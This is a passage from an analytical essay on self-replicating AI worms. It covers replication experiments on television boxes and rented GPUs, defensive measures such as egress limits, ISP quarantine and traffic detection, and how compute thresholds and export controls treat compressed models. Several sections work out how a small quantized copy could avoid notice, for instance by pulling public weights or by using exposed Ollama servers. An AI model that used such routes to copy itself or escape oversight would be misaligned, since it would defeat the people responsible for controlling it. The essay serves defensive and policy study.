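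Stanciuc reports that the whole network would have about as much computing power as 40 H100s. For generating text, that figure is an upper limit. Dividing 52,000 tokens by 40 gives 1,300 tokens a second for each GPU, and an H100 can generate more than that. Gemma uses about 4 billion parameters per token, and each requires one multiplication and one addition, so 1,300 tokens take about 10 trillion operations. An H100 can perform nearly 1,000 trillion a second at 16 bits. If each used only a tenth of that capacity, four H100s would produce as much text as the two million boxes.

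Renting 40 H100s costs $100 to $160 an hour at the prices Air and colleagues give. A criminal who only wanted computing power would do far better to rent it or to steal one server. A worm that can't pay might still use the television boxes, which have no rental fee and, unlike a rented cluster, can't all be turned off by a single company.

In total, the network could write about 4.5 billion tokens a day. That is 15 million messages of 300 tokens each, enough to run personalised scams on a large scale. It could also check many devices at once for weaknesses and work out how to install itself on new ones. All of these jobs can be split into small, independent tasks that aren't urgent.

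It would be much worse at work that needs one capable agent. A model has to finish each token before it can start the next, so 133,000 slow copies cannot combine into a fast one. Each copy would produce about 34,000 tokens a day, which might be enough for one long technical task. A defender could easily change a password or disconnect a machine before the agent had finished writing its next few commands.

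The boxes also could not make up for this by running a stronger model together. They have enough combined memory for thousands of copies of GLM-5, a 372 GB model. But GLM-5 uses about 40 billion parameters per token, ten times as many as Gemma, so at best it would run about a tenth as fast and produce some 3,400 tokens a day. The boxes are equivalent to 40 GPUs, which is far too few to train a new frontier model.

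If Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller model, needs two boxes when quantized to 4 bits, the same two million devices could hold a million copies instead of 133,000. Each copy would be less capable than Gemma, but the model would spread sooner and lose fewer copies when people switched off their televisions.

### "Engineered to succeed"

Gregory Kurtzer, who also objected that the researchers told the programs to spread, had two further complaints about the spreading experiment. Nolan quotes him as saying it was "engineered to succeed, and even then, it failed to demonstrate the headline".

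The experiment has been criticized because the target devices required no password. According to Saxton, Zhou and Freeman left the debugging port on each device open and describe their results as an upper bound for that reason. *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), a Reuters report in the Deccan Chronicle, also mentions that the tests left out some security steps. The open port makes the experiment a poor measure of hacking ability, but it was not designed to measure that. The omission is also less damaging than it sounds because a worm could use a conventional attack to get in and need the model only for the set-up. Kimwolf got into two million devices without any AI.

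Kurtzer's other complaint, that the researchers' own testing software launched the AI programs, is harder to answer. A self-copying agent has to start its successor, and the successor has to run on the weights it received. If outside software starts the agents, and the model behind them is too large for the devices, the experiment tested installation and spreading but not self-copying by Pan and colleagues' standard. Palisade's chain met that standard, though on much better hardware.

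The two sides disagree less about the facts than about how to present them. Zhou and Freeman write that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator", and they claim in their title only that models "may be capable" of replicating. Kurtzer attacked the stronger claim that models can already do it. But the title is in the present tense, while the study's summary puts the ability months away, and only if a trend holds, so people who read only the title could have been misled. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and this warning concerns open-weight models from other companies. That commercial interest is a reason to want the results independently reproduced, but it isn't evidence that they are wrong.

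Red Code argues that autonomous AI worms do not exist yet, but that the technical gap may be closing quickly. In the Engadget article *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) calls the threat "less novel than it seems". This is largely true for owners of cheap television boxes, because the weaknesses that would let in an AI worm have already let in Kimwolf. An AI worm would be new in that it could install itself on a device its author had never heard of. The strongest evidence for this is that Qwen3.5-9B succeeded on eight of nine types of hardware. That experiment did not depend on GLM-5.2, and the agent was a model that fits in about 4.5 GB at 4 bits.

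## How a copy of a few gigabytes can be detected and removed

Zhou and Freeman warn that an AI worm on household devices would have no central server to switch off. Defenders would have to find the copies, and the size of the copies would help, because even a compressed model is far larger than typical malware. It takes up gigabytes, has to cross a network and keeps a processor busy while it runs. AI companies already use the size of their models to guard against theft, and internet providers have experience cleaning up infected household devices.

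### Capping the data that leaves an AI company

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated its stricter ASL-3 protections as a precaution, before determining whether the model required them. The protections include more than 100 security controls. Many are common practice at security-conscious organisations, but Anthropic singled out egress limits as more specific to AI. These restrict how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Copying out a large model therefore takes a long time, and security systems can detect the unusual traffic and block it.

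Anthropic called these controls preliminary. It expected to lower the limits until stealing the weights unnoticed would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had compromised much of its network. The announcement did not include a figure, so the table below uses an invented allowance of 1 GB a day. The transfer time is

days = size in GB ÷ allowance in GB per day

The last column turns the formula round and gives the allowance that would stretch the transfer to 30 days.

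| Model and precision | Weights | Time at 1 GB a day | Allowance for a 30-day transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27B, 4 bits | 13.5 GB | 13.5 days | 0.45 GB a day |
| 27B, 16 bits | 54 GB | 54 days | 1.8 GB a day |
| 122B, about 8 bits | 119 GB | 119 days | 4 GB a day |
| 5 trillion, 4 bits | 2.5 TB | 2,500 days (6.8 years) | 83 GB a day |
| 5 trillion, 16 bits | 10 TB | 10,000 days (27 years) | 333 GB a day |

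Quantization to 4 bits divides every transfer time by four, but this matters far more for the small model. Cutting the larger model's transfer time from 27 years to seven hardly helps a thief. For the 27B model, the time falls from 54 days to about two weeks, not much longer than Mandiant's median of ten days for detecting an intrusion.

A company could respond by lowering the allowance, but it has to let some data out. A service that generates 100 billion tokens a day sends its customers about 400 GB of text, at four bytes per token. The weights of the 4-bit frontier model equal more than six days of that traffic, and those of the 4-bit 27B model equal 49 minutes. An egress limit therefore protects a company's largest model much better than a small student distilled from it, even if the student has kept most of the teacher's skill.

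The limit does not contain weights that are already public, such as those of the Qwen models that copied themselves in Palisade's tests. Other companies could still limit how much data leaves their own GPU servers. At 1 GB a day, the 16-bit Qwen3.6-27B would need 54 days to leave an infected server, whereas Palisade's agents took about 54 minutes for a whole hop to a new server. But the new host could download the same model from a public library, which a limit on the infected server would not prevent.

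Anthropic reports another benefit that does not depend on model size. To set the limits, it had to work out how data leaves its internal systems, which improved its general ability to detect and respond to intrusions.

### Quarantine for infected homes

Outside AI companies, the nearest precedent is the fight against botnets. In March 2026, the United States, Germany and Canada acted against four botnets with more than three million infected devices, mostly cameras, video recorders and Wi-Fi routers, according to 字母榜's *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026). The operators sold other criminals access to these devices, which received commands remotely. Authorities can attack such a botnet by seizing the servers that send the commands. They can also clean the infected devices, which may be the only option against a worm whose copies make their own decisions.

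In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) tested how well devices can be cleaned of Mirai, a worm that gets into household devices through default passwords. At its peak in 2016, Mirai had infected more than 600,000 devices. Over 87% of the infected addresses in the study belonged to consumer broadband networks, so internet providers were well placed to act.

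Their partner, a European provider with several million customers, could respond to a report of an infection by putting the customer's connection in a "walled garden", a quarantine that allowed access to only 41 websites, including online banking and sources of clean-up tools. Anyone who tried to open another page saw a warning with instructions. Customers could release themselves by filling in a form about what they had done, but lost this option after two quarantines within 30 days.

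Between November 2017 and April 2018, Çetin and colleagues randomly assigned 123 infected customers to quarantine, an email with the same advice, or no notification for 14 days. They counted a customer as clean only if no sign of Mirai reappeared during the following 21 days.

| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median duration of infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
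| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notification | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

Quarantine worked significantly better than no notification, while email made no measurable difference. The provider had earlier quarantined a group of 97 customers with a more technical warning, and that group reached 88%.

The high rate without any notification is probably largely due to Mirai running only in a device's memory, so switching the device off removes it. A model copy would need gigabytes of storage and could restart from there, unless it downloaded its weights again each time. Fewer copies would then disappear on their own, and the 92% would be too optimistic for them.

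Comparing quarantined customers with those who were not notified is a better guide. After 14 days, 26% of infections remained without notification and 8% remained under quarantine. Quarantine therefore removed roughly 70% of the infections that would otherwise have lasted, though this figure is imprecise because each group had about 40 customers.

The customers did not need to understand the problem to fix it. About a third of those in quarantine told the provider they had run a virus scanner, but a scanner on a PC does nothing for an infected camera. Around 40% said they had disconnected a device, which would stop an AI copy just as well. The provider could not tell them which device to disconnect, because it could identify the connection but not the machine behind it.

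Providers have little financial reason to do this work, since quarantine takes staff time and annoys some customers. In the earlier group, 18 of the 97 customers complained that they could not work, and five threatened to cancel their contracts. In *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware*, Noroozian also describes quarantine as effective but costly and hard to scale. Çetin and colleagues suggest that governments may have to make providers partly liable for infections on their networks.

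### Large files moving between homes

The provider in the Mirai study relied on reports of infections from the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that tracks compromised machines. Mirai is easy to recognise because it scans the internet constantly and leaves a distinctive mark in the messages it sends. An AI worm that works out a different approach for each device might leave no such mark, but it would still have to move its weights.

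Internet providers can see how much data two addresses exchange, even if the content is encrypted. Homes mostly receive data, and what they upload usually goes to a company's servers. A household that sends 13.5 GB to another household, using its full upload capacity for an hour and a half, is therefore unusual. If the second household later sends the same amount to a third, the pattern is even more suspicious.

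Upload volume alone is weak evidence that a model is copying itself. A security camera that streams video at 2 Mbit/s uploads 21.6 GB a day, more than the weights of a 4-bit 27B model, and the first backup of a family's photographs can be even larger. Both normally go to a data centre, so the destination helps to distinguish them from a model spreading between homes. File-sharing programs are harder to distinguish because they also send identical large files from home to home.

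A copy that downloads its weights from a public library would be much less conspicuous to the provider. Qwen3.5-9B takes up 4.5 GB at 4 bits, and a 100 Mbit/s connection can download that in six minutes. To the provider, this looks like someone trying out a model or installing a game. The library is better placed to detect the copying, since it could notice a sudden rise in requests for one file from households all over the world.

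Compressing a model or splitting it across devices makes each transfer less visible. One television box's share of the 4-bit Gemma model is about 1 GB. But the boxes must exchange intermediate results for every token. At 0.39 tokens a second, each box would send about 34,000 messages a day to the next box in the chain. If the two boxes were in different homes, this traffic would be small but very odd, since a television box has no ordinary reason to be in constant contact with one in a stranger's home.

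Providers would have to pick these patterns out of a growing volume of automated traffic. *Beware the Bots* (2026), a post on POTs and PANs, a blog that advises small internet providers, reports that bots overtook people as a source of network traffic in the spring of 2026 and now account for nearly two-thirds of it. It adds that traffic can already appear unexpectedly. A provider that investigated every unexplained surge would mostly find legitimate software.

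### What a running copy does to its host

After the transfer, the best evidence is on the host machine, and how visible it is depends on the host. The table compares a gaming computer running a 4-bit 27B model around the clock with a television box running one piece of Gemma. The power figures assume the model adds 300 watts to the computer's consumption and 5 watts to the box's.

| Sign | Gaming computer | Television box |
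|---|---|---|
| Storage | A file of about 14 GB | A file of about 1 GB |
| Memory | At least 13.5 GB of the graphics card's memory | About 1 GB of 4 GB |
| Processor | Graphics card busy when nobody is using it | Main processor busy most of the time |
| Electricity | 7.2 kWh a day | 0.12 kWh a day |
| What the owner notices | Fan noise, heat, slow games | Slow menus, stuttering video |

In a home that normally uses 30 kWh a day, the gaming computer would raise consumption by almost a quarter. Its owner would also soon find that new games no longer fit in the graphics card's memory. The television box would add less than half a percent to the bill, and people expect a cheap box to be slow. The two million devices in the Kimwolf botnet suggest that many owners don't notice an infection, or don't know what to do about it.

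Smaller models are therefore harder to detect because they use fewer of a machine's resources and can run on machines that nobody monitors. Slashdot's *Anthropic Warns Small AI Models Could Self-Replicate Through IoT Devices* (2026) quotes an Ars Technica report confirming that Zhou and Freeman quantized the models they ran on such devices.

The weights are a more reliable sign than a slow machine. Copies of a model are identical unless someone changes them, so security software could recognise a known weights file by its digital fingerprint, as it does with known viruses. Finding such a file on a printer or a television box would be strong evidence of an infection, but on a gaming computer it might only mean that the owner likes to experiment with AI.

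### Model servers that nobody is hiding

Surveys of Ollama, a popular free program for running models on one's own hardware, give some evidence of how common legitimate local models are. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. *Ollama Drama*, by the internet-scanning company Censys, counted about 10,600 publicly reachable Ollama servers, of which 1,500 answered a test question.

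*Silent Brothers*, a later survey by SentinelLABS and Censys, found many more hosts, recording 175,108 different ones in 130 countries over 293 days. The two counts cannot be used to calculate a growth rate, because the later one includes every host that appeared at any time during those months. More than a third appeared only once, and a core of about 23,000 accounted for three-quarters of all observations.

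Many of these servers resemble what a defender would expect of a self-copying model. Four-bit formats made up 72% of the quantizations that SentinelLABS observed, and the most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters. Nearly half the hosts advertised tool use. Depending on how the hosts are classified, between a third and just over half were on telecom networks, which include home connections. Residential hosts tended to run their models only some of the time.

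The count leaves out everyone who kept Ollama's default setting or used another program, so legitimate local use must be far more common. Any automatic search would therefore be prone to false alarms. Suppose 100 rogue copies were running among 175,000 ordinary model servers, and a detector caught 95% of the rogue copies while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. It would raise 95 correct alarms and about 1,750 false ones, so only about one alarm in 19 would be correct. A defender would need further evidence, such as signs of a break-in or an owner who had never heard of Ollama.

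Investigators often can't ask a server's owner to remove a copy because, as SentinelLABS warns, they can't identify who is responsible for the server. SentinelLABS could not classify even the network type of 19% of the hosts. It also notes that a cloud company can switch off a customer's machine, but that such powers often don't exist for home networks. According to the Mirai study, a home user's internet provider can still restrict the connection, since it knows who the customer is.

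The exposed servers also give agents a way to run without copying any weights. An agent that consists only of text files could send its requests to a stranger's Ollama server, at the owner's expense and without an account that a model provider could cancel. SentinelLABS found about 5,000 capable hosts that were available 87% of the time on average. Closing them to the public would reduce this risk and leave defenders with fewer ordinary servers to rule out.

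### Removing copies that can come back

Cleaning devices reduces a worm's population only if it is faster than the worm's growth. Let *g* be the rate at which each copy makes new ones, *r* the rate at which defenders remove the copies they have detected, and *f* the share of copies that they detect. If nobody ever removes the undetected copies, the population grows at the rate

½ × [*g* − *r* + √((*g* − *r*)² + 4*gr*(1 − *f*))]

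With a doubling time of two days, which is consistent with Zhou and Freeman's estimate, *g* is 0.35 a day. If half of the detected copies disappear within 26 hours, as in the quarantine group, *r* is 0.64 a day.

| Share of copies detected | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 2 days |
| 10% | 2.1 days |
| 50% | 3.2 days |
| 90% | 11 days |

Quarantine is fast enough to reduce the number of infected devices if defenders detect every copy, but it hardly slows the worm if they find only one copy in ten. The lower detection rate is realistic, since Çetin and colleagues found that the Shadowserver reports covered only about a tenth of the infected addresses that their own sensors picked up in the provider's network on a typical day. The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because it leaves out owners who unplug, reset or replace devices without knowing they are infected.

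A cleaned device is also still vulnerable. Çetin and colleagues infected seven household devices with Mirai in a laboratory, restarted them to remove it, and reconnected them to the internet. Mirai reinfected six of them in less than an hour on average, and the router in under two minutes. Yet only 5 of the 97 customers in the earlier quarantine group showed signs of reinfection in the next five months. Some had changed passwords or left a device unplugged, but the researchers could not fully explain the difference.

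An AI worm would return to a cleaned device more slowly than a conventional worm. By Anthropic's estimate, a small model needs more than a day to prepare a weak device, which gives the owner time to change the password or install an update. This advantage will shrink as small models become faster. An AI worm that uses a conventional attack to get in could also regain access within minutes, even if it then took a day to set up the model.

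If ordinary cleaning failed and the copies were doing serious harm, governments might consider more drastic measures. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, examines three that a country could in principle carry out quickly and alone: exploding a nuclear weapon at high altitude to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, trying to shut down the global internet, and sending specialised AI programs to fight the rogue system. The paper concerns a globally distributed AI that poses an imminent and catastrophic threat, which is far more dangerous than a botnet of television boxes.

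Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), a summary of the findings, reports that none of the three options is reliable and that all could cause catastrophic collateral damage. In an interview with Vox, Vermeer criticised people who propose such "wild options" as though they were workable.

Compression makes these measures even less suitable. For a frontier model, governments would have a limited number of data centres to search and could cut the power to them. A 4-bit 27B model could be in any home with a good gaming computer. Shutting down the internet would stop the worm from spreading, but the weights would stay on the disk and the model could keep running. The worm could spread again once the connection returned. The shutdown would also prevent owners from downloading updates that would protect their devices.

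Programs that search for copies would do less damage, but they would have to run on the same unfamiliar hardware as the worm. They would also need to enter millions of private devices, mostly without the owners' permission, and distinguish a rogue copy from a hobbyist's model.

Governments might also take time to realise that an AI was behind an attack. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack, and a key need was to find out who was responsible. They learned only in the second round, set about a week later, that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack and were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure. A worm that doubled every two days would grow elevenfold in that week. The weights on an infected device would do little to identify who had released the worm, because a public model's file is the same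 whoever installs it.

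## How compute thresholds and chip controls treat compressed models

It may be impossible to find out who released a worm once it has spread, so governments have reason to act earlier, when a company trains a model or buys the chips to run it. The main AI laws in the United States and the European Union identify the most powerful models by their training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. A regulator can estimate this figure before anyone has tested the model. But training compute does not reliably indicate the size of the finished file, and distillation can give a model abilities that a regulator would not expect from its own training compute.

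### Counting the operations

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) estimate the training compute of a conventional language model as 6 × parameters × training tokens, the same formula as for Hintze's retrained models. For every token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations for each. A 27B model trained on 36 trillion tokens therefore needs

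6 × (27 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations

The token count is illustrative. Two much smaller models among the Commission's worked examples were trained on 36 trillion tokens, and the true figure for a model like Qwen3.6-27B may differ.

For a mixture-of-experts model, the calculation includes only the parameters active for each token. The table uses the same figure of 36 trillion training tokens for four models from the copying experiments and compares the resulting compute with the two main legal thresholds, 10²⁵ operations in the EU and 10²⁶ in three American states.

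| Model | Parameters stored | Parameters used per token | Training compute | Share of 10²⁵ | Share of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 26 billion | 4 billion | 0.9 × 10²⁴ | 9% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122 billion | 10 billion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 22% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 58% | 5.8% |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 8.6 × 10²⁴ | 86% | 8.6% |

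On these assumptions, all four models fall below both thresholds. The 122B model has a lower compute estimate than the 27B model, although its file is more than four times as large at the same precision. GLM-5 stands in for GLM-5.2, the only open-weight model that completed Anthropic's spreading experiment. GLM-5's estimate is close enough to 10²⁵ that reinforcement learning after the main training run, which also counts toward the total, could put it above that threshold.

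Developers can also start from their hardware:

training compute = number of GPUs × seconds × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved

The Commission's examples use 989 trillion operations per second for an H100 and assume that training achieves half that rate. Training the 27B model would then take about 3.3 million GPU-hours and cost $8 million to $13 million at the rental prices Air and colleagues give. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations would cost $140 million to $225 million.

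The Commission tells developers to count every operation equally, whatever its precision. Training in 4-bit arithmetic therefore does not reduce the count, and quantizing a finished model leaves its training compute unchanged.

### Where the thresholds lie

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York adopted the same definition when it rewrote its RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). The governor signed the new version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois followed with SB 315. The version its Senate passed has the same threshold and adds yearly independent audits from 2028 (Illinois General Assembly,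 *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The signed law requires developers to send a redacted audit report to the state's emergency agency and attorney general (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

All three laws place their heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments when they release a frontier model. The 27B model would have to be trained on about 617 trillion tokens to qualify as a frontier model. Its developer, Alibaba, has annual revenue of far more than $500 million, but these duties would apply to it only if it also trained a frontier model, and they would cover that model, not the 27B one.

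Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* estimates that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. It adds that a federal executive order set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models but left the director of the National Security Agency to set the compute figure.

Even a frontier model could copy itself without its developer having to report it. Under all three laws, the theft or escape of a frontier model's weights, or loss of control over the model, is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A model that simply moved to another company's servers and hurt nobody might meet neither condition.

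New York's earlier text was stricter. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) listed the "escape of the model weights" as a reportable incident if it was evidence of a greater risk of critical harm, even if no one had been injured. California and Illinois encourage but do not require developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold.

The European Commission generally treats a language model trained with more than 10²³ operations as a general-purpose model, and the EU's AI Act presumes that one trained with more than 10²⁵ poses "systemic risk". The 27B model's training compute is 58 times the first threshold, and the model would have to be trained on about 62 trillion tokens to reach the second. Its developer therefore has several duties, none of which concerns self-copying. It has to adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the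 training data and, unless it releases the model under a free and open-source licence, supply technical documentation.

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. Recital 110, in the Act's preamble, lists models "making copies of themselves" as a possible systemic risk. But the duty to assess that risk does not cover the small models for which copying is easiest.

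The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The capability standard rises as the best models improve. A small model could become good enough to spread across household devices while remaining well behind the frontier, so the Commission would probably have to rely on its impact, and by then the model might already be spreading as a worm.

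Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules by evaluating models before release, restricting access to them and imposing fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Its AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

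The pressure is mainly to raise the threshold. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would soon pass 10²⁵ operations, the threshold set in 2023. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. A higher threshold would keep the rules focused on the frontier and leave small models even further below the threshold.

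### What compression does to a model's legal status

A quantized frontier model is still legally a frontier model, because the definitions depend on how a model was trained. For a distilled student model, the count of training compute starts again from zero.

| What someone does to a frontier model | California, New York and Illinois | EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Its developer quantizes it | Still covered | Still covered, as the same model |
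| An outsider quantizes it | The original developer remains covered; the outsider is probably not | The outsider does not take on a developer's duties |
| A company trains a separate, smaller student on its outputs | The teacher's training compute does not appear to count | The teacher's training does not count, but generating private training text does |
| Its developer cuts a smaller model out of its weights | The original training probably counts | The original training counts |

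The state laws' exemption for outsiders depends on how they define a frontier developer. California and New York cover a person only if that person has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to reach the threshold. Illinois's wording is looser and covers anyone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". In WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, Kudon, an opponent of the bill, argued that this would typically cover small companies that adapt open models. The text more naturally refers to computing power that the person actually used, though Kudon's reading is possible because the total for a modified model includes its original training. Either way, a small company would be exempt from the duties reserved for developers with $500 million in revenue.

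The EU guidelines are more specific about distillation. A developer can leave out the compute used to train the teacher, but has to include the compute used to generate synthetic training data that is not public. Suppose a teacher that uses 500 billion parameters per token writes 1 trillion tokens for the 27B student. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this adds

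2 × (500 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 10²⁴ operations

and raises the student's total from 5.8 to 6.8 × 10²⁴. It would take about 4.2 trillion generated tokens to push the student over the EU threshold. Discarded text counts too, so if the developer kept only one answer in ten, 420 billion tokens in the final training set would be enough.

This rule is hard to apply to a model distilled from a closed one. Developers have to estimate their compute to within 30%, but someone who collects answers from a commercial service usually doesn't know the size of the model behind it. Synthetic text that is already public on the web does not count.

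Under the guidelines, anyone who modifies another company's model becomes responsible for the result if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. The European Commission expects this to happen only in exceptional circumstances, according to its *General FAQ*. For the 27B model, that threshold is 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations. Quantization-aware training on a billion tokens would take 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations, about 12,000 times less.

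The one-third rule would also have missed the students of DeepSeek-R1. Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens, which for the 32B model comes to about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. Even if all of DeepSeek's 800,000 samples had filled their limit of 32,768 tokens, three passes through them would have taken

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (79 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.5 × 10²² operations

or less than half a percent of the original training. This was enough for the model to come close to R1 on several reasoning tests. The European Commission bases the rule on the expectation that a modification of a third or more will change a model significantly. That is a safe assumption, but distillation shows that a much smaller modification can do so too. The Commission calls the one-third figure "indicative", and its underlying test is whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk have changed significantly,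 so it could still treat a distilled model as an exception.

The 2025 text of New York's frontier AI law explicitly covered some distilled models. It defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of compute to train, or one distilled from such a model at a compute cost of more than $5 million. The 2026 amendment removed the distillation clause, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms.

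The old clause would have covered a 27B model trained from scratch on a frontier model's outputs, since the training would cost $8 million to $13 million. It would not have covered R1's students, because R1 was not a frontier model by New York's definition and the 32B student's extra training cost at most $21,000 to $34,000 at H100 prices. The clause also applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million on training frontier models, so a small company distilling someone else's model would have remained exempt. Its main effect would have been to make the largest developers include their own small models in their safety plans.

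The definition left other gaps because it required a "supervised learning technique" and a student with capabilities similar or equivalent to the teacher's. A company could have argued that reinforcement learning with grades from a teacher was not supervised learning, or that its student was noticeably weaker. Restoring the clause would therefore close only part of the gap, but it would at least keep a large developer's most portable models under the same safety plan as their teachers.

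### Controls on chips and cloud customers

American export controls apply to the chips themselves. In October 2023, the US Commerce Department set limits on sales to China and some other countries, based mainly on a chip's total processing performance:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Chips that score 4,800 or more need a licence or, for some consumer products, a notification to the department. A chip usually performs about twice as many operations per second when each operation uses half as many bits, so lowering the precision does not change the score much. The scores below come from the manufacturers' published speeds.

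| Host | Where it appeared | Approximate score | Reaches 4,800? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Palisade's runs with the 122B model | 15,800 | Yes |
| A100 | Palisade's runs with the 27B and 35B models | 5,000 | Yes |
| RTX 5090 | Hintze's retraining test | 6,700 | Yes |
| DGX Spark | Runs the 122B model at 4 bits | 2,000 | No |
| Old storage server without a GPU | Findley's test of Gemma | Below 100 | No |
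| Television box | Anthropic's test of Gemma | Below 100 | No |

The export-control score measures a chip's speed, but a host first needs enough memory to hold the model. Nvidia responded to the limit by designing a slower gaming card for China, the RTX 5090 D, which kept 32 GB of memory. A later version has 24 GB, still enough for a 4-bit 27B model. The DGX Spark is far below the limit but has 128 GB of memory. Quantization reduces the memory a host needs, and a self-copying agent can tolerate a slow processor, so quantization helps a model move from controlled chips to uncontrolled ones.

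Export controls also apply to the sale of chips, not to what runs on them afterwards. They do not target any of the four countries where Palisade rented its machines. Fewer advanced chips in China would mean fewer hosts there, but the controls do not stop a worm from breaking into servers elsewhere. In January 2026, the Commerce Department relaxed its policy towards China, agreeing to consider exports of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case. An H200 has 141 GB of memory, so one could hold the 119 GB version of the model that Palisade ran on two H100s.

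The United States came closest to controlling the models themselves in January 2025, when the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of some closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule exempted open-weight models. In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind it.

Controls on cloud computing would reach agents that rent their hardware, as the agents in METR's original scenario do. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. The rule was still a proposal a year later, when President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind it. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security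 Act, a bill to extend export controls to chips that customers use over the internet.

The identity check would help against self-copying. AISI found that models struggled with similar checks at financial services, though an agent with a human accomplice could get past them. The reporting duty would not help, because it applies to training and a copy only has to run. A single H100 working at half its peak speed would take about 6,400 years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

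An agent that breaks into a rented server would not face an identity check, because the cloud company has already verified the customer renting it. That earlier check would still help with the clean-up, because the company would know whom to contact.

### Does efficiency defeat the threshold?

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued against these thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing, because better data, better training methods and the use of compute after training let smaller models outperform larger ones. R1 is an example. Its base model, V3, uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to DeepSeek's technical report, which works out to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about a third of the EU threshold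 and a thirtieth of the American one, yet R1 was one of the strongest open-weight models of early 2025 and the source of six capable student models.

If the compute needed for a given ability halves every *h* months, an ability that first appears at *C* operations comes within reach of a smaller training run of *c* operations after

months = *h* × log₂(*C* ÷ *c*)

Suppose an ability first appears in a model trained with 10²⁶ operations. If the densing law's halving time of three and a half months also applied to training compute, a 27B model trained with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations would have the ability after about 14 months. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the halving time for language models was about eight months, which gives 33 months. Both figures are extrapolations, and neither is based on the skills needed for self-copying.

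Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds for a more limited purpose the same year in *Training Compute Thresholds*. Training compute tends to rise with capability, developers can estimate it before training begins, and outsiders can check it. They therefore recommend it as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, and advise against using it alone to decide which safeguards a model needs. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would exclude most companies, because few can spend the $140 million or more that this much compute would cost, and those that can could also pay for serious testing.

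A strong defence of SB 53's threshold is that it serves the law's stated aim of tracking the frontier without burdening smaller companies behind it. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, with instructions to keep them aimed at the frontier. The legislature acknowledged in the law that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. The threshold was not intended to cover self-copying by small models.

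*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, 2023) argues that a better training method lets more people reach an existing level of ability, but also lets the companies with the most compute go further. If efficiency doubles, a company with 10²⁶ operations gets the equivalent of 2 × 10²⁶, and one with 5.8 × 10²⁴ gets the equivalent of about 1.2 × 10²⁵. The larger company still has 17 times as much, so it will usually discover a dangerous ability first, which gives governments time to prepare before the ability spreads.

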